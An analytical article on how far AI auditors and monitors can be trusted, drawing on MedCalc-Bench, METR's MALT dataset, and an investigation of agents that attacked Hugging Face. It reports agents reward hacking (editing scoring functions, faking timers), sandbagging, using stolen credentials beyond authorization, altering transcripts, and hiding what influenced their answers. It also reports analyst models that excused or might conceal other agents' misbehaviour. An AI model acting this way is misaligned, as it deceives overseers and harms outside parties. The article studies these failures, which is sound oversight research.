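In a second stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated each score from the case report and question, without seeing the original label. It could search the web and run Python code. Ye and colleagues again ran it five times and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, which produced new labels for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the original label by more than 5%, and another 66 marked the question as unanswerable.

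Three physicians (a pediatrician, an anesthesiologist and an oncologist) then worked out their own answers to 50 of these 286 disputed items without seeing either label.

| Label | Matched the physician's answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 50 |
| Recalculated | 37 of 50 |

This is much better evidence than the seven critiques, but it concerns the new labels rather than the auditor's written reasons. The percentages also don't apply to the whole test set, because Ye and colleagues favored items where the two labels differed most.

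Only one physician answered each item, so the results don't show how often physicians would have agreed with each other. Some of the questions have more than one defensible answer. A case report may cover several weeks, and the question may not specify which day to score. Official rules also change, such as those for converting opioid doses into an equivalent amount of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. A daily dose of 100 mg therefore converts to either 1,200 or 470 mg of morphine.

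### When the verdict and the reason come apart

An auditor can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If it had rejected the anion gap label because it thought the sodium value was wrong, the audit's count would still have been correct, since the label was wrong. But anyone who used the critique to repair the labeling process would have fixed the wrong thing.

Models often get right answers on MedCalc-Bench despite errors in their steps. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, checked the formula, extracted values and arithmetic in each answer as well as the final number. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, although part of the drop came from a stricter rounding rule.

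A language model did this checking, and Wang and colleagues compared its judgments with those of people on 46 questions. The model agreed with experts 90% of the time about whether the formula was right, while non-experts agreed with experts 72% of the time. But the model agreed with experts less often than non-experts did about the type of error, in all six categories reported. For arithmetic errors, the model agreed with experts 74% of the time and non-experts did 96% of the time. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a model can be better at detecting an error than at identifying its type.

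An auditor can also give a persuasive reason for a wrong verdict. It might reject a correct methadone conversion, accurately quoting the older guidance and linking to an official document. This kind of failure does distort the count, and a reader who doesn't know the guidance has changed would probably uphold the critique.

Finally, the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. An auditor might accept a label mainly because the label was in its prompt, then justify the verdict with a paragraph about the formula. Even if everything in that paragraph is true, a reader who relied on it would expect the auditor to reach the same verdict without seeing the label, and might be wrong.

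Consistent results across repeated runs can't rule out any of these failures. Repetition removes random errors, as a vote among independent auditors does, but a model that misreads a phrase or relies on an outdated rule may do so in every run. In the second stage of the MedCalc-Bench work, at least four of the five runs had agreed on each new label, yet 13 of the 50 labels that physicians checked didn't match the physician's answer. A model that always follows a label in its prompt will also be consistent, and may give the same irrelevant explanation each time.

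### Whether models disclose what influenced them

To test whether a model's stated reasoning is truthful, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The best-known early results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the study used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail were not signs of honesty.

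Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of the 10,276 cases where it changed their answer. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These higher figures don't prove that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the grading was different. Young graded the responses mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, but also used a second method that combined keyword rules with a panel of three models. The two methods differed widely on hints that attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. Claude found an acknowledgment in 54% of these cases and the second method in 97%. Young did not check either method against human labels,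 a weakness this test of truthful reasoning shares with many audits.

Young found that models acknowledged a hint least often, at 36%, when it claimed that they had given the wrong answer themselves in an earlier conversation. This is similar to showing an auditor an earlier verdict. By a rough keyword count, models also mentioned hints far more often in their private reasoning (88%) than in the final answer that a user sees (29%). For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some final answers may have been too short to mention anything, but the gap matters for auditors because people who check one usually read its final critique and not its private reasoning.

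Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on ordinary benchmark questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested eleven models with coded hints, such as an arithmetic expression that a model has to solve to find the suggested answer. The models tended to write out their use of the hint even when they could have decoded it silently. The researchers warn that this habit could therefore disappear if developers train models against a monitor that reads their reasoning.

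*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of language models used as judges. Six older models chose the better of two answers or stories and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached irrelevant labels to the two texts, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", then swapped the labels. The table shows how much the swap changed the share of cases in which a judge chose the first text, and how often the judge's reasons mentioned the label.

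| Judge | Texts | Label | Change in choices | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Factual answers | Date | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Date | 29 points | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Author's ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the date, but the reasons it gave never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which hardly affected its choices. A judge's reasons can therefore omit a strong influence or include something that had almost no effect. The judges also ran on settings meant to make their output repeatable, so running them again would not have exposed these mismatches.

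### Whether readers catch the auditor's mistakes

A person who reads an auditor's critique may defer to it. Researchers call this overreliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or letting the system make a decision when it should not.

Explanations can make overreliance worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied on a model's answers more when it explained them, including when the answers were wrong. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this effect. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who labeled data and saw a language model's explanations agreed more with the model's labels and, as a result, with each other. A research team could easily mistake that higher agreement for evidence that the human labels were reliable.

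But explanations can also help people find errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. This second group agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones, even though that was the highest correction rate in the experiment.

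The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, but a physician checking a critique of a medical score may have to read a long case report and look up the current guidance. *Prompting in the Dark* notes that written explanations are hard work to read and verify, and that they help less when checking them takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

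The LSAT figures also show how little the seven upheld critiques prove. If one critique in three were wrong, a reader who made no mistakes would still uphold seven randomly chosen critiques in a row about 6% of the time. A reader who upheld 89.2% of the sound critiques and caught 47.5% of the wrong ones would uphold all seven about 16% of the time. Physicians judging cases in their own specialty may well be more careful, but the study didn't measure how often they catch a wrong critique.

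### Making reasons checkable

An audit team can make checking easier by having the auditor quote the exact words that support each claim. A simple program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, and a person can then judge whether it supports the claim. In the anion gap example, the words "hemoglobin 17.1 g/dL" next to a field labeled "albumin" would reveal the error at once. Quotations are less useful for showing that something is missing, because someone has to search the whole report to confirm that it never gives an albumin value.

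Quotations may also make verdicts steadier if the auditor has to collect them first. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes with quotations before giving any verdict, then score the texts using only those notes, which they could not edit. The researchers showed the judges false labels for two summaries, then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the five judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the reveal. With the locked notes, they changed 5% to 22%. Asking the judges to consider a list of criteria, without locking any evidence, made almost no difference. These were small models, and most of the pairs were paraphrases of similar quality, so the result does not show that the verdicts became more accurate.

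Calculations are easier to check, because a program can repeat them. When Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write code for its calculations, its arithmetic errors on MedCalc-Bench fell from 426 to 91. But it chose or wrote the wrong formula about as often as before (776 times, up from 757) and misread more values from the case reports (416, up from 301). Supplying the correct formula from a library, without code, reduced formula errors to 211. Rerunning a calculation confirms only the arithmetic, so someone still has to check the formula and the inputs.

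If a quotation and a calculation establish that a label is wrong, it doesn't matter whether the auditor's written reasons truthfully describe why it rejected that label. But an undisclosed influence could still lead the auditor to accept wrong labels, and people are least likely to read the labels it accepts. Auditing a sample with and without the original label, similar to the earlier test with marked and unmarked items, would help detect this.

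People who check the auditor should give a blind verdict first, like the clinical-trial reviewers described earlier. *Prompting in the Dark* recommends such measures, which make people think before accepting an AI system's answer, and cites evidence that they reduce overreliance. The three physicians in the MedCalc-Bench study followed such a protocol for the recalculated labels, but the physician who reviewed the seven critiques did not. A stronger test of the critiques would use a random sample of accepted and rejected labels. A physician would calculate each score, read the auditor's critique, and then record separately whether the verdict and the stated reason were right. Counting how often the physician's first answer changed, and whether it improved, would show how much the critiques help or mislead.

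## AI auditors tested on human-reviewed agent transcripts

In the MedCalc-Bench study, physicians gave blind answers to only 50 disputed items. Human reviewers have labeled many more transcripts for whether an AI agent misbehaved. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, released these labels in October 2025 in a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). Each transcript records what an agent wrote and did during one attempt at a task.

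METR runs agents on software and research tasks to measure what they can do, and an agent that cheats can get a score it didn't earn. METR had begun using language models, which it calls monitors, to find runs with cheating, but it had no reference labels for checking how well the monitors worked. The need for such checks has grown since then. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software.

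In this test, the monitor classifies raw transcripts rather than reviewing another system's flags, and people audit its classifications. The results are still relevant to audits by language models, because an auditor given a flagged transcript has to make the same judgment as the monitor.

### What the dataset contains

MALT covers two main kinds of misbehavior. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its environment in an unintended way. One agent, asked to make a training script run faster, skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. A positive label requires only an attempt, so a failed hack counts.

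| Transcripts | Number | Reviewed by people? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural misbehavior | 171 | Yes |
| Prompted misbehavior | 1,505 | Yes |
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

The natural examples include 103 reward hacks and 32 runs in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left. METR found the reward hacks by looking into anomalous scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and having a model classify some transcripts. A person reviewed each one before METR included it.

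METR also looked for natural sandbagging but found none, apart from agents that gave up early. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR had Claude Sonnet 4 edit those mentions out. All the reasoning in the dataset went through the same editing step, and a check of 100 runs found no wrong edits.

The reward-hacking test uses a small number of real hacks. There are many more sandbagging examples, but almost all of them come from one model that was instructed to sandbag, and some are blatant. In one edited transcript, the agent's reasoning includes the words "I want to sabotage this task". METR warns that good results on such examples don't show that a monitor would catch subtler sandbagging.

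### Setting a threshold

METR's monitors read each transcript in chunks and gave a score from 0 to 10, with a reason. Turning scores into flags requires a threshold. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%, so it looked at the threshold that flags 5% of benign transcripts and counted how many misbehaving ones scored above it.

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 benign transcripts and 100 misbehaving ones.

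| Lowest score flagged | Benign transcripts flagged | Misbehaving transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (2%) | 70 |
| 8 | 40 (4%) | 82 |
| 5 | 60 (6%) | 88 |
| 1 | 150 (15%) | 95 |

No single cutoff gives exactly 5%. Flagging every transcript that scores 8 or higher, plus a random half of those that score 5 to 7, would select 50 benign transcripts and about 85 misbehaving ones. METR found that monitors rarely used the scores between 0 and 10, so the jumps between cutoffs can be much larger in practice.

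At a 5% false-positive rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. GPT-5 did best overall. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, which leaves traces in the code, but it made sandbagging harder to detect.

The 5% false-positive rate is an estimate. If about 51 of the 1,014 confirmed benign transcripts score above the threshold, the Wilson interval is 3.8% to 6.6%, and it applies only to new transcripts of the same kind. The main test was also fairly easy, because METR compared each kind of misbehavior with entirely benign runs and left out borderline material, such as an agent solving a puzzle by brute force, which a monitor might mistake for reward hacking.

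### Cases that a model helped to find

People confirmed every natural example, so the model that helped with the search could not fill the dataset with false alarms. But they could confirm only the cases that a search had found. If a reward hack had a plausible score and none of the keywords, and the model also missed it, it would probably have ended up among the presumed benign transcripts, which METR left out of its scoring. The measured sensitivity therefore applies only to hacks that at least one of the searches could find.

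The model-assisted search could inflate the scores, because a monitor may do especially well on cases that a similar model picked out. A sensitivity of 87% means the monitor caught about 90 of the 103 reward hacks. If the search had supplied 30 of them and the monitor caught all 30, it would have caught about 60 of the other 73, or 82%.

Undetected reward hacks could matter more. METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign labels are wrong, or about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural examples in the dataset. It's unclear how many of those are reward hacks. If 100 were and the monitor caught half of them, its true sensitivity would be 69%. METR's monitors did fail to flag a few obvious reward hacks that METR discovered by other means.

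Selection by a model is much less of a concern for sandbagging, because METR knew which runs it had instructed to sandbag.

### The 2026 rerun

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, partly because METR had since relied on AI analysts to investigate an incident at Hugging Face. They used two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

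Every auditing model caught one especially clear reward hack. OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solves programming-contest problems. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Hall and Thompson report that the auditing models missed some trickier reward hacks.

Monitors sometimes miss obvious cheating too. In an example from METR's original test, an agent told to speed up a program altered the scorer's clock so that the program would seem a thousand times faster. A comment above the altered code described it as a "performance trick" affecting how the scorer measured time. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers". Anyone who read only this explanation would have thought that o4-mini had checked for this kind of cheating.

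According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the rerun, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking. METR's best result was 11 points lower and also came from GPT-5, so a stronger model can't explain the improvement. Luck probably doesn't fully explain it either, since the Wilson interval for METR's 90 catches out of 103 is 80% to 92%. The two tests may have used different transcripts, because METR has published only 7,179 of its 10,919. Different ways of handling tied scores could also move the figure by several points. Whatever its cause, the gap is a reason not to treat either number as a fixed property of GPT-5.

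Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. A different prompt might have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. If an auditor is more likely to refuse items that look dangerous, the items it does label are not a fair sample. Auditors may also switch models automatically. In tests of AI investigators described in *How good are slop-vestigators?*, Opus 5 often fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through. An error rate measured for one model would not apply to verdicts that came partly from another.

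The rerun added a second dataset, made up of risky behavior by agents working for real users. This is useful because a threshold that flags 5% of benign test runs may flag a different share of benign runs in ordinary work. For example, a user may have approved a shortcut in a message the monitor never sees. If the false-positive rate in real use were 10%, the monitor would raise twice as many false alarms as expected from the MALT results.

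### False alarms at scale

How many false alarms reviewers face per real case depends mainly on how common misbehavior is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them and severe attempts to avoid monitoring in about as many. The table applies a monitor with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate to 100,000 transcripts, first at a 2% base rate and then at 0.1%.

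| | 2% misbehave | 0.1% misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving transcripts | 2,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 1,960 | 98 |
| False alarms | 4,900 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 29% | 1.9% |
| False alarms per real catch | 2.5 | 51 |

At either base rate, people would have to read more than 5,000 transcripts, some of them very long.

According to OpenTools, the study projects 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, or 1.5 per catch. This ratio is lower than in either column of the table. With a 5% false-positive rate and 98% sensitivity, it would require a base rate of about 3.3%. It would also fit 100,000 transcripts with a 2% base rate if the false-positive rate were about 3%. The projection is therefore plausible for fairly common misbehavior but would be far too optimistic for rare misbehavior.

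Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining cases quickly raises the false positive rate. The next table estimates this increase by applying the bell-curve model from signal detection theory to METR's result for reward hacking. The estimates are rough because the monitors' scores bunch at the two ends of the scale.

| Share of misbehavior caught | False-positive rate | False alarms among 98,000 benign transcripts |
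|---|---|---|
| 87% | 5% | 4,900 |
| 95% | 13% | 12,800 |
| 99% | 33% | 32,100 |

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. This seems right if people must read every flag, at least when misbehavior is as rare as in these examples.

A monitor's scores can still help people decide which transcripts to read first. In an experiment by Anthropic on its own pre-release audits, an automated auditor exposed only one of three models that engaged in sabotage. Its report and overall metrics did not reveal the other two, but a human auditor found them by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behavior.

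### Estimating how common misbehavior is

Hall and Thompson are much more positive about using these models to estimate how common misbehavior is on average. Companies already use monitoring this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's three main ways of measuring alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

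The argument for using AI auditors to estimate prevalence is that the estimate doesn't depend on knowing which flags are right. A company has to examine each flag if it wants to stop every sabotage attempt, but if it only wants to know whether sabotage occurs in 1% or 5% of runs, it can tolerate many mistakes as long as it knows roughly how many to expect.

Simply reporting the share of transcripts flagged doesn't work, however. This table uses the same monitor, with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate.

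| True share misbehaving | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 6.9% |
| 4% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 23.6% |

If 2% of transcripts contain misbehavior, the share flagged is more than three times the true share. If 0.1% do, it is about fifty times the true share and almost the same as if no agent had misbehaved. False alarms and misses would be equal in number only if 71% of transcripts contained misbehavior. For sandbagging, where the monitor misses about 20% of cases, they would be equal if 20% of transcripts contained it.

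The flagged share is more reliable for measuring changes over time. If misbehavior rises from 2% to 4% of transcripts, the flagged share rises by 1.9 points, close to the true increase. But this works only if the false-positive rate stays the same. If that rate rose from 5% to 7%, perhaps because the agents had moved to less familiar tasks, the flagged share would rise by about as much with no change in behavior. As in Crayton's audit, a difference in the classifier's errors would look like a difference in what it was measuring.

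A stricter threshold would suit this purpose better than the 5% one. Under the same bell-curve model, a monitor with METR's results for reward hacking could use a threshold that catches only 60% of hacks but wrongly flags only 0.6% of benign transcripts. If 2% of transcripts contained hacks, the monitor would flag 1.8% of all transcripts, close to the true rate. That is partly luck, because if only 0.1% contained hacks, it would still flag 0.65%.

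Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds when misbehavior is common or when the count is corrected using human labels, but not for a raw count of rare events. The correction also requires a precise false-positive rate, and the interval calculated above, 3.8% to 6.6%, is wider than the 2% rate that the monitor would be used to measure.

### How much a stronger monitor helps

MALT provides little evidence about whether the newest models are better monitors. If GPT-5, a 2025 model, already catches 98% of the reward hacking, a perfect monitor could gain only two percentage points, and a few mistaken or debatable human labels could hide that gain. The sandbagging test leaves more room for improvement, but the best result hardly changed between METR's test (78%) and the rerun (around 80%).

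Detection rates varied much more in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), where three monitor models caught 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of a set of recorded incidents. If these figures are taken at face value, replacing the weakest model with the strongest would cut missed incidents from about 80% to 20% of the total.

Part of that gap may exist because OpenAI tuned the instructions for the strongest model. METR suspected a similar effect in its own test, where the Claude models did rather poorly. All the monitors in that test used the same prompt, which nobody had refined.

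Catch rates also depend on both a monitor's skill and how readily it flags activity. If two monitors were equally skilled, each with a d′ of 2.5, one that wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless activity would catch 79.6% of incidents, while one that wrongly flagged 0.04% would catch 20.4%. A fair comparison would set each model's threshold to the same false-positive rate, as METR did, and ideally tune the instructions for each model.

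Like MALT's natural examples, recorded incidents are limited to those that someone or something noticed. If an earlier monitor found many of them, a new monitor that resembles it has an advantage, and nobody can score a model on unrecorded incidents.

A newer model isn't always better. In *How good are slop-vestigators?*, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.4% for its investigations and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%, partly because Astra was worse at choosing which findings to report. Writing an investigation report differs from scoring a transcript, but the result is a good reason to test an auditor on the actual job rather than rely on its general reputation.

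### A random sample of unflagged activity

OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models in successive stages: probes that read a model's internal activations, a language model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. The system passes the activity that one reviewer flags to the next reviewer, along with a random 5% of the unflagged activity.

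As with the random retesting of patients whose chlamydia tests agreed, OpenAI can scale up the number of misses it finds in this sample, here by a factor of 20, to estimate how many the earlier reviewer made in total. OpenAI can also use these misses as examples to improve the earlier reviewer.

The estimate depends on the next reviewer's accuracy. When incidents are rare, that reviewer's false alarms can far outnumber the real misses, as in the earlier example of auditing unflagged items, so people would have to check its reports before OpenAI extrapolated from them. The estimate would still omit incidents that both reviewers overlooked, and finding those would require a person to read some of the activity that both had passed.

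Rare incidents may not appear in the sample at all. The chance of at least one missed incident appearing exceeds 95% only if there are at least 59 of them. Finding none in the sample can therefore show that misses are not very common, but it doesn't rule them out, and even a few would matter if the incidents were severe.

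## An incident investigation delegated to AI analysts

METR later used AI analysts to investigate a real incident, without the kind of human labels that MALT's transcripts already had when METR tested its monitors on them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, in sandboxes meant to keep them apart, when about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages without permission. About 700 of these agents then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, mostly to learn how OpenAI would score their work. Three researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods and findings.

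The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). If the average was three million, a person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need almost a century to finish them. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, a model could read everything in about ten minutes. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one instance managing many others. They used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI.

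GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation. It accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased OpenAI model accounted for nearly all the rest. So some of the transcripts the analysts read came from copies of the same model.

### Labels behind the published figures

The investigators ran twelve "sweeps", each searching all the transcripts for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another instance of Sol then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and reported how common and serious the behavior was. This second step resembles the audits of flags described earlier, except that the same model did both steps.

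The analysts sorted messages by type, such as questions or results, and by project. To sort by type, they used text-matching rules, most of which they wrote themselves. To sort by project, Sol picked out the important messages in each stretch of transcript and summarized their context, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one of 56 kinds of work.

| Published finding | Source | Known weakness |
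|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Text search for the board's address | Little judgment involved |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol sweep | No measured error rate |
| 97 of 100 agents that joined at the peak wanted access to the scoring system or information about it | Sol's reading of their reasoning | Nobody inspected the labels in detail |
| At least 20% of agents were clearly interested in altering their own records | Sol sweep | Looser criteria gave about 50% |
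| 3 to 6 agents considered alerting people | Sol sweep, minus false alarms | Number of misses unknown |
| About 60% of messages concerned the attack at its height | Terra's labels | The underlying database probably includes messages that agents failed to send |

Some of these figures depend heavily on definitions. The sweep for the attack also counted activity that clearly supported it, such as searching the internet for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some of the 700 agents may have taken part only briefly. The investigators report that over 90% of 533 agents joined the attack, but that group included only agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board.

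The text-matching rules assigned a type to 93% of the 1.2 million entries on the board, but nearly all of those were fragments of files. Excluding the identified fragments, the rules classified only 46% of the remaining entries. The investigators suspect that most of the unclassified entries were fragments too, in which case the rules classified much more than 46% of the real messages.

Terra could not reliably distinguish messages about tampering with records from messages about tricking the scoring system directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. Suppose that 700 messages belong to the first category and 300 to the second, and that the model puts 30% of each in the other category. The counts will be 580 and 420, but the total will still be 1,000. Merging therefore removes the effect of confusing the two categories, but the merged count doesn't show which was larger, and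 it still includes any messages that belong in neither. The published report keeps the two separate in its breakdown of one coordinating agent's assignments, so that split deserves more caution than the merged figure.

### Checks that needed no human labels

The investigators tried to spot-check the analysts' work, but the agents' messages were hard to understand out of context, and the analysts produced well over a thousand pages. During their first two visits, the investigators mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that appeared throughout the material, for a stage of some project.

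The investigators could check some of the analysts' work against known answers. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the analysts helped build a method for estimating them. In about 139,000 tests, the investigators hid a known time and had the method estimate it from the times around it. The median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The method was less accurate where known times were sparse, with one error of about nine hours.

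Another test relied on every message having an author. The investigators sampled messages at random and had analysts search the transcripts for the author. If the search failed, either the data were incomplete or the analyst had missed something. On the second visit, when the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, the analysts found the authors of 3 out of 15 messages about the attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI found 6. The analysts had therefore missed at least half of the authors who were in the transcripts, which made the data look less complete than they were.

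On the third visit, with the larger set of transcripts and instructions to keep trying, an analyst traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them, and 6 more to a likely author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity. The Wilson interval for 99 out of 100 is 94.6% to 99.8%, so that is a little stronger than the sample alone supports. (The published breakdown of the 100 messages adds up to 101.)

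These tests don't show how well the analysts judged behavior. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents can do very substantial software projects when progress is easy to verify, but are much weaker at strategic judgment and at modeling adversaries. Deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone is closer to the work they are weaker at.

The only published error count for a behavior sweep comes from the search for agents that considered alerting people. It produced 10 hits, of which 3 to 6 were real, so 40% to 70% were false. The same share need not apply to the 700 agents flagged as attackers. If the 10 hits came from different transcripts, the sweep wrongly flagged at most about 0.5% of all transcripts. At that rate, the roughly 600 transcripts without an attack would add only about three agents to the 700. The false-positive rate was probably higher for the attack,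 because many agents discussed it or used its results, which is easier to mistake for participation.

Agents had also altered parts of at least 96 of the transcripts under review. The true number is probably higher because the sweep missed some cases.

The investigators expect that other errors remain. An early draft of one figure left out a large amount of data, and they didn't notice for some time. Another analyst invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Lost data lowers a count, and invented findings raise it. Random labeling errors make counts of very common behavior too low and counts of rare behavior too high, as with the share of transcripts that METR's monitors flagged.

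### Siding with the agent under review

GPT-5.6 Sol also showed a more systematic bias. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have too.

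Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, cites an agent's misleading description of a malicious code change as representative of the most severe attempts to deceive people that the investigators found. If Sol could understate the severity of a case like that, it may have rated others so low that no person read them.

This bias makes counts of deception too low. If 60 transcripts contained deception and the analysts excused a third of them, the count would be 40. A second review by the same model might not recover any of the missing 20, and in the example above it made the description worse.

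The same habit can make counts of teamwork and achievement too high, because agents' own accounts tend to make their projects sound organized and successful. The agents on the board spoke of owners, deadlines and vetoes, and often respected them. But one agent announced a risky action and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected within about 40 seconds. An analyst that took the announcement at face value could record it as a working approval system. The investigators warn of both effects and say the analysts' quirks probably also affected their impressions in less predictable ways.

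### If the analysts were deceptive

The investigators also acknowledge that their method was not robust to analysts that deliberately misled them. They had reason to worry because copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had joined in activity the copies knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might make the analysts more inclined to cooperate with the agents too. Sol had also cheated often in the METR test mentioned earlier. eWeek (2026) reports that METR estimated Sol could handle tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

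A deceptive analyst would most likely make counts of misbehavior too low, and it could do so with very few false labels. If 5 of the 1,300 transcripts showed a serious plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, an analyst that hid all five and labeled everything else correctly would be 99.6% accurate but would report no such plans. It could also shift blame, for example by describing the unreleased model's behavior more harshly than Sol's, which would raise the unreleased model's count and lower Sol's.

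Most of the investigators' checks would not have caught an analyst leaving out entries. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages, but mostly they read what the analysts had selected, so they were unlikely to see an omitted entry. Repeating the sweep with the same model could omit the same entries again. Accurate timestamps aren't much reassurance either, because a deceptive analyst would have no reason to falsify them.

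An analyst from another developer would have less reason to protect Sol, though it could still share some of Sol's mistakes. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have. thezvi (2026) reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that Greenblatt's main takeaway was that nobody has good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing and why.

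### Quotations and counts

Some of the findings don't depend on the analysts' labels. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", which is good evidence that it knew it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. In other quotations, agents press each other to risk failing their own tasks for the benefit of the group, and agree to do it. Readers can judge these passages for themselves. The attack itself is even better established. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI had linked it to the agents.

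But a quotation shows only that something happened at least once. The analysts found most of the passages the investigators read. OpenAI limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many others. An agent's stated reasoning can also omit what influenced the agent, as the experiments with hints showed.

Claims about how many agents did something, or why most of them did it, depend on the labels. The number of attackers is probably more reliable than the labels for motive, because an attack leaves commands and messages that an analyst can find, while motives are more open to interpretation. Sol classified about 60% of the 100 agents as mainly interested in the scoring system and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts, but the investigators say these motives were often hard to tell apart.

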